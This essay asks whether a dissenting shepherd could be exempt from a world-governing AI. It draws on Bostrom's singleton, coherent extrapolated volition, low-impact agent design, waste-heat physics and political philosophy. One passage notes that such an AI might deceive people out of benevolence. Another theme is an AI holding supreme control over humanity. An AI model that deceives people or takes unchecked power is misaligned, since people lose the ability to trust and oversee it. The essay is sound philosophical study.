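# Whether anyone can be exempt from the decisions of a globally dominant AI

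## What it would mean to be exempt from a dominant AI

Suppose a single AI governs the world. It controls security, resources and the physical environment everywhere, and it acts on an idealized version of what humans want. Most people are glad of it, but Ruth, who keeps sheep in a valley, never agreed to its rule. She doesn't want its medicine or advice, and she asks it to leave her and her valley alone.

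Philosophers and AI researchers have written about worlds like this one since the early 2000s, mostly to work out what such an AI should do for humanity as a whole. Ruth's request raises the narrower question of whether a person or community that refuses the AI's rule could be exempt from it. This is hard to answer partly because "exempt" can mean different things. An AI could stop giving Ruth orders and still transform her life. It could also bind her to all its decisions, even if it weighed her wishes in each one.

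### The power that Ruth refuses

The usual name for an agency this powerful is a *singleton*. The philosopher Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defined the term as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. He wrote that its powers include blocking any threat to its existence or supremacy, from inside or outside, and effectively controlling the main features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. Ruth's singleton is an AI, but a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, or even a moral code that everybody enforces on everybody else could also be one.

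Because the AI controls territory, it decides who holds the valley, and Ruth can stay on her land only if the AI lets her keep it. The AI's power to prevent threats narrows her options further. Bostrom remarks that a world government on Earth would not count as a singleton if independent space colonies or alien civilizations were within reach. By the same reasoning, if Ruth held territory that the AI could not retake, the AI would not be a singleton, and she would have no singleton to be exempt from. Any exemption she gets must therefore come from the AI not using power that it has over her.

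Ruth might find it hard to tell whether the AI was holding back. Bostrom suggests that a superintelligent singleton could make itself almost undetectable in its inhabitants' daily lives, subtly enforcing only background conditions such as security. Ruth might then go for years without seeing any sign of the AI, but so might neighbours who never asked it for anything. Her daily experience would be the same whether the AI had granted her request or ignored it.

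### Whose wishes the AI acts on

An AI has an *idealized-value target* if its goal depends on what people would want under better conditions rather than on what they want now. The best-known target of this kind is *coherent extrapolated volition* (CEV), which the AI theorist Yudkowsky (2004) introduced in a paper of the same name. In the paper's example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A does what he asked but doesn't help him. Yudkowsky calls the sense in which Fred wants box B his *volition*. To *extrapolate* a volition is to work out what someone would choose if they had knowledge, time and self-control that they lack.

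CEV does this for humanity. The AI would do what people would agree they wanted if they knew more, thought faster, had become more like the people they wish to be, and had grown up farther together. In Yudkowsky's account, the strength and clarity of a preference matter as well as how many people hold it, so a strong, clear preference of 10 percent of humanity might counter a weak, muddled preference of 60 percent. It should also take less agreement to stop something than to make it happen.

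Yudkowsky later restated the proposal on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles. *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* uses an example to show what the AI should do when people's wishes conflict. Nearly everyone would want the AI to save them from extinction, but no amount of reflection would make everyone want the same pizza topping, so the AI should prevent the extinction and leave the choice of topping to people. CEV therefore leaves people alone on many matters without anyone having to ask. Ruth still has a problem when nearly everyone else agrees on something and she doesn't.

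Alignment research has largely moved away from this picture. *Positive Alignment* (2026) treats CEV as a historical precursor, questions whether human flourishing must extrapolate to one coherent endpoint, and plans for a messy collection of actors instead of a single superintelligence. CEV is still the most useful case for Ruth's question because it combines one supreme power with the claim that this power acts on her behalf.

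The *extrapolation base* is the set of people whose idealized wishes count. Arbital proposes that it include every human being now alive. Ruth is therefore included, though she didn't ask to be and can't opt out. The reasons for this boundary are clearest for very young children and for uncontacted tribes who have never heard of AI. Arbital counts them even though they cannot vote for or against anything. It argues that ignoring the wishes of powerless living people would be worse than ignoring those of the dead, and that these people will live in the future the AI shapes. Their relatives might also be offended if they were left out, and "everyone alive" is a simple boundary for people to agree on.

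Consent isn't one of these reasons. They apply to Ruth as much as to the tribe, and the AI would treat her refusal as one more fact to extrapolate from. A better-informed Ruth might not refuse. Yudkowsky thought it wrong for one person to treat another this way. In his view, if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, others should accept that, because people extrapolate each other badly and like to meddle. He held that different precautions apply to a superintelligence.

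### Exclusion and exemption

*Exemption* means being free from the outcomes that the AI produces. It differs from *exclusion*, which means being left out of the extrapolation base, so that one's wishes do not shape the AI's goal. Ruth could be excluded and still be affected by the AI's decisions, or she could be exempt even though the AI counts her wishes.

| | The AI's outcomes reach them | The AI's outcomes do not reach them |
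|---|---|---|
| **Included in the base** | A libertarian 5 percent whom the rest of humanity outweighs | Ruth, if humanity's idealized wishes agree on leaving her alone |
| **Excluded from the base** | The would-be tyrant whose domineering side the AI has stopped counting | A civilization too distant for any causal contact |

Yudkowsky considers a case in which his own wishes are counted but outweighed. He supposes that a 95 percent majority might want a world in which people can sometimes affect one another without consent, and that he might later turn out to be in the 5 percent whose philosophies lead to pure libertarianism. He writes that he would then have thrown away his one chance to free humanity, but that this would still be better than being dead.

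Cederborg, in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, is much more worried about this. He argues that Steve, one of the billions of people in the base, has no meaningful influence over which preferences *about Steve* such an AI adopts, because everyone else's wishes outweigh his on that subject as on every other. If Ruth were in Steve's place, being included would give her a very small share in every decision, including those about her own treatment.

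Ruth could still end up included and exempt, but only if the others' idealized wishes came out that way. A reader who disliked CEV's power to coerce once proposed to Yudkowsky that minorities should have their rights "not over me, but over themselves." Yudkowsky declined to build that in because he thought starting from individual wishes would be irreversible, though he left humanity free to choose it afterwards. Any exemption for Ruth under CEV would therefore depend on the AI's decision rather than limit what the AI may decide.

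The distant civilization has the clearest exemption, because it comes entirely from distance and nobody has to grant it. Bostrom notes that many singletons could coexist if they were too far apart to affect one another. Arbital also argues against counting every intelligent being in the universe, partly because many of them may want things that humans would find appalling. Ruth lives on Earth, so distance can't exempt her.

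The would-be tyrant comes from a safeguard that Arbital describes in case 90 percent of humanity, even after honest extrapolation, would endorse a world in which they had rights themselves and could create artificial people and hurt them. The AI's sponsors would then regret having built it. Under the safeguard, the AI first works out the CEV of everyone alive, ignoring any worry the extrapolated people might have about being checked. It then works out the CEV of the project's contributors alone, weighted by how much each contributed. This second CEV can only accept or reject the first as a whole. If it accepts, the AI carries out everyone's CEV.

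If the contributors' CEV rejects the first version, the AI starts again with everyone alive and discards every extrapolated decision process that, given unchecked power, would neither extrapolate other people's wishes nor care about their welfare. The contributors' CEV then accepts or rejects this fallback version, and the AI shuts down after a second rejection. Arbital defends the filter by arguing that objections to it are self-defeating, because anyone who thinks it fine to act unilaterally has no grounds to complain when others unilaterally stop counting that part of them.

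The filter removes part of a person's decision-making, so someone may lose some of their weight in the calculation and keep the rest. People whose domineering side is filtered out still live under the result, with no territory of their own and less say than before. Animals are in much the same position. Arbital's proposal leaves them out of the base and relies on people who care about animals to use their influence to protect them.

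It isn't clear whether Ruth would pass the filter. She has no wish to rule anyone, which should count in her favour. But the criterion, taken literally, concerns what she would do with unchecked power, and a hermit might use it to shut other people out and never think about them again. That is indifference to their welfare, even if it harms no one. Ruth's wishes could therefore count for less even though she asks only for distance, while those of the tribe that cannot ask for anything are counted. She would still be just as much within the AI's reach.

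### Three grades of exemption

Suppose the AI agrees to Ruth's request. It might be promising to free her from its commands, from its deliberate interference, or from all its effects. These promises differ enormously in value and in how anyone could check them.

Freedom from commands means that the AI gives Ruth no orders and that she need not obey the orders it gives others. She can test this by disregarding a directive and seeing whether she is penalized. But this freedom may do little for her. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) distinguishes authority, the standing to issue commands that give other people real reasons to act, from coercion, and gives the example of an AI assistant that will not let its user buy meat. Such an assistant can prevent the purchase without ordering its user to do anything.

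A world under CEV might work like that throughout. Yudkowsky guessed that humanity would choose a small set of universal background rules, which people would experience as the behaviour of nature and not as regulations. His example of a current background rule is ageing. He also denied that a CEV would have any moral authority, and hoped that it would "shut up and help." If rifles stopped wounding people, nobody would have forbidden Ruth to shoot. In such a world, she and everyone else would be free of commands, whether or not they had asked to be.

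Freedom from deliberate interference is a broader exemption. The AI may not act *in order to* change Ruth or her valley. Suppose it dams the river upstream, the pasture dries out, and Ruth has to move. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) restates a test by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner for whether the AI intended this effect. The AI intended Ruth's departure if it would have been just as content to leave the river alone had her departure been guaranteed anyway. If it would still have wanted the dam, for the electricity, her departure was a side effect. The formal definition applies the test to the smallest set of effects that, if guaranteed, would make the AI just as content not to act, so an AI that wanted both the electricity and the empty valley would have intended both.

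*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) describes a way to build an agent that passes. The paper considers "delicate" parts of the world, such as a person's political beliefs, which an AI should not use as a means to its ends. An agent can have an incentive to control something only if a causal path runs from its action, through that thing, to its goal. The method cuts that path. In simplified form, the agent picks the action *a* that maximizes *U*(*a*, *Z*ā), where *U* is its total reward and *Z*ā is the state the delicate part would have been in had the agent taken some default action ā. If Ruth is the delicate part, the AI scores every plan as though she were living as she would have under the default action. It gains nothing by driving her out, so it has no reason to try.

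The AI also loses no points for building a dam that ruins Ruth, because its score is calculated as if she were undisturbed, whatever actually happens to her. Farquhar and his co-authors say that their agent may still systematically affect the delicate part as a side effect, and that the method is safe only where this part is *stable*, meaning that undirected actions are unlikely to damage it. Their example is a puzzle box, which opens to the right touch but survives use as a mallet. They call proving stability an open challenge. A sheep farm downstream of an AI that rearranges rivers is unlikely to be that stable, and the more the AI can do, the less Ruth is protected by its lack of any incentive to harm her.

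To confirm that the AI had granted this second kind of freedom, someone would have to examine its objective and work out what it would have done in other circumstances, because the dry pasture would look the same whether or not the AI had granted that freedom. The AI's own assurance would not be enough, since *Position* (2026) points out that a CEV agent would deceive people if it concluded that idealized humanity endorses some benevolent deception.

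Freedom from all effects would protect Ruth from the dam whatever its purpose. The dam's harm to her is an *externality*, an effect of someone's action on people who took no part in choosing it. (Ruth and the AI would probably disagree about whether she took part when it consulted an idealized version of her.) We need a *baseline*, a situation to compare with the results of the AI's actions, before we can say that it has had no effect on her or has not made her worse off.

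Researchers who try to limit an AI's side effects have found that this choice matters a great deal. *Low impact agency* (2023), a review of their work, describes measures that compare the actual state of the world with a baseline state, and in particular which further states can still be reached from each. This comparison detects harms that would not be visible in the valley today. Ruth's fields might look untouched while the AI assigns all the surrounding land to others, and her children would then have nowhere to graze a second flock.

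The baseline could be the valley as it stood on the day of Ruth's request. But an AI that had to keep the valley that way would have a reason to stop her from felling her own trees. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) calls this kind of bad incentive interference. The baseline could instead be whatever would happen if the AI did nothing. According to the same paper, an agent is then not penalized for harms that its inaction would also have caused, and once the AI runs the dam, doing nothing may flood the valley.

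One could also compare Ruth's life with a world in which nobody had built the AI. Bostrom says a singleton could prevent arms races that might end in extinction. Ruth might be dead in a world without the AI, so it could treat her very badly without leaving her worse off. An AI that manages rivers and climate physically affects everyone within its reach. Unless the promise named its baseline, neither Ruth nor anyone checking on her behalf could tell whether the AI had kept it.

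## The case that nobody can be exempt

Some effects of a world-governing AI would reach Ruth no matter what it promised her. A critic can go further and argue that exemption makes no sense under such an AI, because an agent that could change anything is responsible for whatever it leaves as it is. The critic claims that the AI makes a decision about Ruth even when it does nothing, that some of its rules apply everywhere, and that every option open to it leaves somebody worse off. Some of these claims are much stronger than others.

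### Leaving someone alone is also a decision

A government that does nothing about a remote valley may not know about it, or may lack the money to send anyone. The AI knows about the valley, has compared the consequences of acting and not acting, and could do either. If one of Ruth's ewes dies of a disease the AI could have cured, the AI let the ewe die.

Yudkowsky accepted a version of this point about the programmers of CEV. They would hope to pass the large choices on to humanity, but he wrote that "The decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision." Similarly, if Ruth gets the valley back because humanity's idealized wishes favor it, those wishes have still determined what happens to her.

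Ruth could herd sheep exactly as she pleases and still be part of a plan by the AI to keep the world varied. Bostrom notes that a singleton could contain an enormous variety of agents pursuing their own goals. He adds that a good one might deliberately maintain a range of different societies, since a world with only one system has no alternative if that system goes bad.

This establishes less than it seems to. If a man thinks of robbing a sleeping stranger but walks on, his decision matters to the stranger, but he hasn't governed him. Similarly, the AI's choice to leave Ruth alone makes it partly responsible for how she lives, but it doesn't rule her as it rules her neighbours, with their new medicine and rerouted rivers.

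If "exempt" means that none of the AI's decisions concern Ruth, then nobody can be exempt, because granting her an exemption would itself be a decision about her. This follows from the definition, so it doesn't show whether her request is worth making. In practice, though, it means the AI can't treat leaving the valley untouched as neutral. If it could have stopped a flood there and didn't, it can't blame the damage on the weather.

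### Rules that apply everywhere

Yudkowsky expected a CEV to choose background rules, which he wanted to be few enough for people to learn and to work in ways they could understand and predict. But he also called these rules universal, and the critic argues that no place can be exempt from a universal rule.

His own example is ageing. Once the AI can stop people ageing, it might do so for everyone, for nobody, or for those who want it. If it stops ageing for everyone, Ruth stays young against her will. If nobody gets the treatment, her neighbours die for the sake of a rule. Making it optional seems to exempt Ruth completely, because she grows old while the people in the next valley don't.

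Yet the option changes Ruth's situation even if she never uses it. Her grandmother died because everyone did, whereas Ruth would die because she had turned down the alternative, and her children would know it. They might plead with her to change her mind, which nobody could have done with her grandmother.

An AI that started from individual wishes, a design Yudkowsky rejected as irreversible, would still need some universal rules. Somebody has to settle what counts as an individual and how one person's wish interacts with another's. If Fred wants to graze the pasture that Ruth wants to keep empty, a rule must determine whose wish wins, and that rule binds them both. Even the most individualist arrangement therefore has at least one rule for everyone, about where one person's domain ends and the next begins.

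That is a sound argument against exempting anyone from all the rules, but a weaker one against exempting them from most. Yudkowsky presented the background rules as a guess about what would make a pleasant world, and he left them out of the AI's starting design partly because the guess might be wrong. A universal rule can also restrict people very little. For example, a rule that made it impossible to build a plague would apply to Ruth but wouldn't prevent anything she was going to do.

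### Whether the AI could act without making anyone worse off

A *Pareto improvement* is a change that makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. If the AI could confine itself to Pareto improvements, Ruth would hardly need an exemption, since nothing it did could leave her worse off. Cederborg argues in *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* that it couldn't, because in a group as large as humanity, anything a powerful AI might do, including nothing, makes things worse for someone.

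In one version of CEV, each person has a delegate, and the delegates bargain over what the AI should do, on the assumption that chance will settle the vote. A person who wants everyone else to suffer has an advantage, because the others will concede a lot to stop him voting for it. A proposed fix would let delegates vote only for Pareto improvements. Cederborg replies that there are none, so the delegates would have nothing to vote on.

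His argument needs only two people. Bob believes that a powerful AI has a duty to punish heretics, and he would rather have no AI than one that neglects this duty. Dave is a heretic and doesn't want to be punished. If the AI punishes Dave, it makes him worse off than he would have been without it. If it spares him, it makes the world worse by Bob's standards, and nothing it gives Bob will make up for that. Bob also objects to an AI that does nothing, because it too would leave Dave unpunished.

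In a gentler example from Cederborg, nobody wants to hurt anyone. Two followers of the ancient Egyptian gods agree that a powerful AI ought to restore ruined temples. But the Egyptians took the stones of one temple to build another, and the two men disagree about which temple the AI should rebuild. Each would rather lose the stones in an accident than see them go into the wrong temple. Almost everyone else would be content with either temple, but the AI still can't please both men.

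These examples assume unusual preferences. For one thing, no amount of compensation would satisfy Bob. One reader of Cederborg's argument replied with a case in which compensation works. Nine heretics and one fanatic share a machine that makes twenty cakes, and the fanatic dislikes a heretic's getting a cake exactly as much as he likes getting one himself. If each heretic gets one cake and the fanatic gets eleven, he gains eleven and loses the equivalent of nine, so everyone is better off. Cederborg's argument therefore works only if at least one person cannot be compensated at all.

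Bob would also have to keep his view under extrapolation. Yudkowsky imagines that Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. The AI would not count the killing as part of Fred's volition, because a Fred with less hatred would be horrified by it. Bob's case is different if his sense of duty is one of his deepest values, since more knowledge might not change his view at all.

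Some evidence suggests that views like Bob's are common, at least at first. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* reports a survey of 1,084 people. In the United States, the United Kingdom and Pakistan, 11 to 14 percent agreed that if hell didn't exist, people should create it to punish the evil forever. The same respondents also chose "forever" when asked separately how long such people should suffer, and said that at least 1 percent of humanity deserved it. Nobody asked whether they would accept compensation, and they might change their minds after long reflection. But Cederborg's argument requires only one person like Bob, out of eight billion, whom neither would sway, and it would be surprising if there were none.

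So the claim is probably true of people's actual preferences, but it is much less clear that it counts against exemption. The AI harms Bob only in the sense that Dave goes unpunished somewhere else. If that is a harm, then Ruth may be harming Bob too, by living quietly in her valley and holding her own opinions about God. No government has ever passed a law that was a Pareto improvement by this standard. Economists who use the term normally leave such complaints out, often without noticing.

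Ruth has to decide whether to leave them out as well. If she wants her pasture undisturbed and doesn't mind what happens beyond the ridge, the AI could give her that. But if she hates that the AI exists, she is in Bob's position, and no arrangement inside the valley will satisfy her.

The claim that even inaction leaves someone worse off has another weakness, because it is true only if we compare inaction with a world that has no such AI. If we compare it with a world in which the AI exists but does nothing, inaction cannot make anyone worse off, because the two are the same. Cederborg can answer that somebody will still object as soon as the AI acts, so there may still be no improvements available.

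### Effects that reach the valley

Suppose we set aside Bob and the temples and count only what changes in Ruth's own life. A good deal still reaches her.

| Effect | How it reaches Ruth | What preventing it would take |
|---|---|---|
| Sunlight | Solar collectors in space shade the Earth | Leaving a clear path for the light |
| Waste heat | Energy use elsewhere warms the whole planet | A limit on everyone's heat output |
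| Orbits and air | Satellites cross her night sky, and gases spread through the atmosphere | Limits on what others launch and release |
| Disease | Visitors, birds and stray sheep carry it in | Sealing the valley, or eradicating the disease everywhere |
| Information | She hears how people live outside | Censorship |
| Departures | Her sister moves away and her wool buyer stops buying | Making other people stay as they were |

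The physical effects depend on engineering, and an AI that controls the whole environment could make most of them small, for example by keeping satellites dark and removing pollution from the air. But it would have to do this deliberately, and the people who wanted the satellites would have to accept some disadvantage.

Disease is harder because it travels in both directions, so neither choice keeps Ruth's flock separate from everyone else's. If the AI eradicates a sheep disease everywhere, her flock benefits from medicine she refused. If it leaves out her valley, the disease may survive there and spread back to other people's flocks.

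The only way to protect someone completely from information is worse than the information's effect on them. Ruth's husband may have died of something that people outside the valley can now cure in an afternoon. She might prefer not to know, but the AI could guarantee that only by controlling who speaks to her. A valley cut off from the world would also lack the processes that Bostrom lists as limiting the damage when a state goes wrong, including emigration, technology that filters in from abroad, and the example of societies that are doing better.

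Ruth would probably feel other people's departures most. Her sister leaves for a city where nobody is ill. The wool buyer's customers can now get any cloth they like for free. After a few years the school closes and the vet retires, and the valley may no longer support the life that Ruth asked to keep. The AI has only made offers that other people accepted, and has done nothing to Ruth herself. It could save her community only by withholding those offers from people who never asked for an exemption.

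### Sunlight and waste heat in numbers

For sunlight and heat we can estimate how large the effect would be. The Earth's temperature settles where the heat it radiates equals the sunlight it absorbs. In the energy balance given by Murphy, in *Limits to economic growth*, leaving out human energy use for the moment,

*F*(1 − α) / 4 = σ*T*⁴

where *F* is the sunlight arriving above the atmosphere, about 1,360 watts per square metre, and α is the fraction that the Earth reflects, about 0.293. The constant σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ and relates temperature to radiated heat. The 4 is there because the Earth catches sunlight as a disc but radiates from a whole sphere, which has four times the area. The left side comes to about 240 watts per square metre, which gives a temperature of 255 kelvin. Murphy then adds 33 kelvin for the greenhouse effect, and the result is a realistic 288 kelvin, or 15 °C.

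Temperature varies as the fourth root of the sunlight. A loss of 1 percent of sunlight therefore lowers it by about a quarter of 1 percent:

255 × (1 − 0.99^¼) ≈ 0.64 kelvin

*Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) models the greenhouse effect differently, assuming that the atmosphere holds back a fixed fraction of the outgoing heat. The quarter of a percent then applies to the full 288 kelvin, so the cooling is 0.72 kelvin. Neither figure includes feedbacks, such as the spread of ice, which reflects more sunlight and cools the planet further.

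Dimming the sun by 1 percent would take away 2.4 watts of sunlight per square metre. Balbi and Lingam put the warming effect of the greenhouse gases people have released at 2.7 watts per square metre, so the dimming would change the Earth's heat balance about as much as those gases have, in the opposite direction.

An AI might cause this by surrounding the sun with solar collectors. If they were spread evenly and took 1 percent of the sun's output, the Earth would lose about 1 percent of its light. At an ordinary rate of growth, this would take many centuries. Murphy calculates that energy use growing tenfold every century would match the sun's entire output in 1,300 years, so it would reach 1 percent in about 1,100. The AI could also leave a gap in the collectors for the Earth. Ruth would then have normal daylight, but she would have it because of that design choice.

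Waste heat would become a problem much sooner. Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. Balbi and Lingam take world energy use in 2022 as 180,000 terawatt-hours, a steady rate of about 20.5 terawatts, or 0.04 watts for each square metre of the Earth's surface. One percent of absorbed sunlight is about 1,220 terawatts, roughly 60 times as much. At 3 percent growth a year, energy use would get there in

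ln 60 / ln 1.03 ≈ 139 years.

Murphy's figures give a similar result. He starts from 18 terawatts and assumes slower growth of 2.3 percent a year, so energy use reaches 1,000 terawatts in 2200 and passes 1,220 about a decade later. An economy run by an AI might grow much faster than either rate. At 10 percent a year it would reach the threshold in 43 years, when Ruth could still be alive even without the AI's help.

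This much waste heat would warm the Earth by 0.64 kelvin on Murphy's model or 0.72 on Balbi and Lingam's. Both estimates are probably a little low. For a heat output of 1.2 watts per square metre, Balbi and Lingam's equation gave 0.36 kelvin of warming, while detailed climate simulations had given between 0.44 and 0.54. Balbi and Lingam cite modelling in which a rapid rise of about 6 kelvin might be enough to collapse biodiversity worldwide. By their equation, waste heat would cause that much warming if it equalled 8.6 percent of absorbed sunlight. At 3 percent growth, it would reach that level only about seventy years after reaching 1 percent.

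Some regions produce much more of this heat than others. UCAR's *Anthropogenic Heat Flux* gives 0.39 watts per square metre for the continental United States and 0.68 for western Europe, more than fifteen times the global average. A remote valley would produce very little, but winds and currents carry heat around the planet, so Ruth's summers would warm along with everyone else's.

None of this is a forecast. *Revisiting the physical limits to economic growth* found that, across a plausible range of assumptions, waste heat either never limits growth or does so within a few hundred years. In Curtis and Lugauer's model (*Waste-Heat and Economic Growth in the Very Long Run*, 2025), the outcome depends on how quickly people learn to produce more with less heat. If that knowledge improves faster than productivity, which grows at 1.9 percent a year in the model, the planet doesn't warm. They estimate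 the actual rate at 0.4 percent. The energy source also matters, because solar panels on the ground mostly use sunlight that would have warmed the Earth anyway. Balbi and Lingam calculate that perfectly black panels would add only about 30 percent as much heat as nuclear or fossil power producing the same energy.

The AI would therefore choose the amount of waste heat. It could choose a low amount, but not for Ruth alone, because there is only one atmosphere. To exempt her from the heat, it would have to restrict the energy use of eight billion other people. If everyone who refused the AI's rule had a right to exemption from all its effects, each of them would have a veto over how the rest of the world lived.

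### Being affected and being ruled

A simple reply to all this is that Ruth was never isolated. Power stations on other continents were warming her valley before anyone built the AI. Her sister could always have moved away, and strangers always set the price of wool. Nobody would say that those strangers ruled her. If someone can affect her without ruling her, then a list of the AI's effects, however long, doesn't show that she can't be exempt from its rule.

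Yudkowsky seems to have seen little wrong with such dependence. He called sometimes being affected without one's consent a deep part of human existence. He also wondered whether people might have to pay some attention to where humanity as a whole was heading, instead of living in a cave without fear of the majority, and suggested that having to do so might not be bad.

Political philosophers have argued about the same distinction when asking who should have a vote. According to the *all-affected principle*, everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. Goodin (2007), in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives*, pointed out that applying this principle is circular, because whom a decision affects depends on what is decided, and that depends on who takes part. To avoid the circle, Goodin argued, we should include everyone whom any possible decision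 might affect, which gives almost everybody a vote on almost everything.

The rival *all-subjected principle* gives a say only to people whom a government coerces or binds by its laws. A French law on farm subsidies may ruin a farmer in Kenya, but France doesn't tax her or send police to her door. On this view, she may have a complaint about fairness but no claim to vote in France.

Under Goodin's version of the all-affected principle, Ruth is entitled to a say in everything the AI does, wherever she lives and whatever it promises her, because an AI that can do anything might affect anyone. Under the all-subjected principle, however, she can be outside its rule if it gives her no orders and uses no force against her. She would then lose her claim to a say, as someone who gives up citizenship loses a vote. This could leave her worse off if the AI's decisions about energy and climate still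 shape her life.

Universal background rules are a difficult case for the all-subjected principle because they command no one and only stop people from doing certain things. A similar problem arose in a debate about immigration. Abizadeh (2008), in *Democratic Theory and Border Coercion*, argued that a state coerces foreigners when it guards its border and therefore owes them a say in how it does so. Miller (2010) replied in *Why Immigration Controls Are Not Coercive* that keeping people out only prevents them from doing one thing and leaves other options open, whereas coercion forces a person to do something in particular.

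If Miller is right, an AI that makes plagues impossible to build has not subjected Ruth to its rule, because she can still do everything she wanted to do. But if it blocked every option except one, it would determine what she did as surely as if it had given her an order. Whether background rules subject her to the AI's rule depends on how many there are and what they leave her free to do.

The comparison with ordinary neighbours also has a limit. At present the temperature of Ruth's valley results from billions of separate choices, and nobody can change the total. Bostrom says that all singletons share the ability to solve coordination problems like this one. Under the AI, the valley's temperature becomes a policy. Ruth could then reasonably ask the AI to justify it, which she couldn't ask of several million motorists. But having a duty to justify a policy to someone is not the same as having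 authority over her. Foreigners often have a fair complaint about a country's policy without being subjects of that country.

### Worse off than what

If the AI cannot avoid affecting Ruth, the most she can ask is that it not make her worse off, and whether it does depends on the baseline used for comparison. The best-known attempt to set a baseline comes from the theory of property. Locke held that a person may take land or goods from nature provided that "enough and as good" remains for others. Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, read this *Lockean proviso* as requiring that taking something into ownership not leave other people worse off than if it had stayed free for anyone to use.

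Two of his examples fit the AI closely. Someone who owns the only water hole in a desert may not charge whatever he likes, because without his claim the others could have drunk there freely. A medical researcher who invents a drug may refuse to sell it except on his terms, because without him the drug would not exist. By this test, the AI does Ruth no wrong when it keeps a medicine it invented from her. Sunlight is more like the water hole, because Ruth had it before the AI arrived. If the AI's collectors take some of her sunlight away, the AI owes her something.

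How much the AI owes depends on which situations are compared. Suppose Ruth has 50 hectares and 100 sheep when the AI takes over. Twenty years later, after poorer summers and the loss of her wool buyers, she lives about as well as she would have with 80 sheep at the start.

We might compare this with a world without AI. Suppose there was a one in three chance that a war would have destroyed the valley in those twenty years, and that otherwise Ruth would have kept all her sheep. On average she would have had about 67. With 80 she is better off, so the AI owes her nothing. This baseline is the closest to Nozick's. It depends on a forecast about a world that never existed, and the AI would be best able to make that forecast.

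Cohen (1995), in *Self-Ownership, Freedom, and Equality*, made the related objection that Nozick compares the owner's taking the land only with nobody's taking it, and ignores other ways people might have divided or shared it. Ruth could likewise object that people might have built a different AI that left the sunlight alone, or agreed to build none and avoided the war by treaty. She may be better off than she would be with no AI, but still much worse off than she had to be.

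If the baseline is the status quo on the day of the takeover, Ruth is 20 sheep short and the AI must make up the loss. This baseline is easy to measure, and it is probably what she has in mind when she asks to be left alone. But it protects whatever people happened to hold on that day. The labourer who helps Ruth at lambing owns no land, so it gives him almost nothing, though he may have refused the AI as firmly as she did.

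The third possible baseline is an equal share of the world's resources, and the result depends on which resources we count. The Earth has about 149 million square kilometres of land, or a little under 2 hectares for each of 8 billion people, much of it desert or ice. Ruth holds more than 25 times that, so the AI could take most of her valley and give it to others while still leaving her an equal share. If we also count the energy of the sun and the material of the other planets, all of which the AI controls, an equal share would be worth vastly more than any farm, and the AI has kept nearly all of Ruth's share for itself.

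So Ruth is 13 sheep better off, 20 worse off, or far above or below her due, depending on the baseline, though nothing in the valley has changed. Once someone fixes the baseline, the AI could in principle make sure that she never falls below it. Nozick allows a person to take what the proviso would otherwise forbid if he compensates the others for what they lose, so the AI could send Ruth fodder or buy her wool at the old price. But those are dealings with the AI, and she asked to have none. If she turns the payments down, the AI can keep her from becoming worse off only by preventing the losses, and for many of them that means restricting her neighbours.

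## Self-governing communities with a right to leave

Some of Ruth's trouble comes from being the only person in the valley who refuses the AI. She might do better among people who had all refused. They could settle together under their own rules, and people with other ideas could do the same elsewhere. One body above all the communities would stop them from attacking each other and ensure that anyone who wanted to leave could do so, but would otherwise do very little.

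Supporters often call this arrangement an *archipelago*. Each community in it is an *enclave*, a territory whose inhabitants govern themselves within fixed limits, and the body that polices the borders and limits is the *enforcer*. Supporters accept that enclaves would be subject to the enforcer, but they think that if its powers are few and fixed, people can live in almost any way they like, including ways the enforcer would not have chosen for them.

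### Nozick's framework for utopia

Nozick ended *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* with a thought experiment. You imagine the world you would most like to live in, and it comes into existence with its inhabitants. But the inhabitants have the same power, so anyone who would rather live elsewhere can imagine another world and go there. This continues until some worlds are stable, meaning that nobody in them can imagine a lasting world they would prefer. As Thousand Nations' *Robert Nozick's Framework For Utopia* (2009) points out, leaving or creating a world takes no money or effort in this thought experiment, so a tyrant's world would empty at once. Nozick compares the stable worlds to firms competing for a worker, and concludes that each person would receive from their world what they contribute to it.

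Nozick didn't expect these worlds to look alike. According to the Fraser Institute's *A Framework for Utopia* (2023), he lists dozens of people, among them Socrates, Buddha and Frank Sinatra, and asks whether one kind of life could be best for them all. In his real-world version, a minimal state protects people from violence, theft and fraud and enforces contracts, and any number of voluntary communities can exist inside it. A commune could abolish private property and a religious town could restrict which books people read, though the state could do neither.

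Nozick also thought that a small community could restrict its members more than a nation could. A nation should let people opt out of its schemes, but a kibbutz may refuse to let one member keep her wages, even if the exception would be easy to make. Members of a kibbutz meet the nonconformist every day, whereas citizens of a nation only know that she exists. That knowledge may make them miserable, but Nozick denies that it harms them. On his view, Bob, who wanted heretics punished wherever they lived, has no grounds for complaint about a heretic in another community.

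Nozick is equally firm with lone dissenters. If so many people want to live in communes that too few are left to sustain any other kind of community, a dissenter has to conform. Nozick says that this doesn't violate her rights, because she has no right to other people's help in living differently. He would presumably have told Ruth the same as people left her valley.

### Kukathas's islands

*The Liberal Archipelago* (Kukathas, 2003) asks even less of the communities. *Illiberal groups in a liberal society* (Norton, 2021) explains the book's metaphor, in which a liberal society is the sea and the associations that people form are islands in it. The society is liberal because people can create islands and move between them, however illiberal life on any one island is. Most liberals think that freedom to associate and to leave is necessary for a society to be liberal, and Kukathas thinks it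 is also sufficient. He would give minority groups no special rights, but let them run themselves illiberally.

Kukathas describes a free society as competing and overlapping jurisdictions, with no hierarchy among them. He doesn't reject every role for a state, as Mises Review's *The Inviolable Conscience* (2005) notes, but he doubts that one could serve merely as Nozick's framework. Natural Rights Libertarian's *Has Nozick Failed to Give Us Utopia?* sets out his reasons. A state that protects the right to leave has to decide how easy leaving should be. It also has to raise taxes, which might destroy communities that produce little surplus. Kukathas concludes that the state would itself offer people a way of life, and would have the force to defend it.

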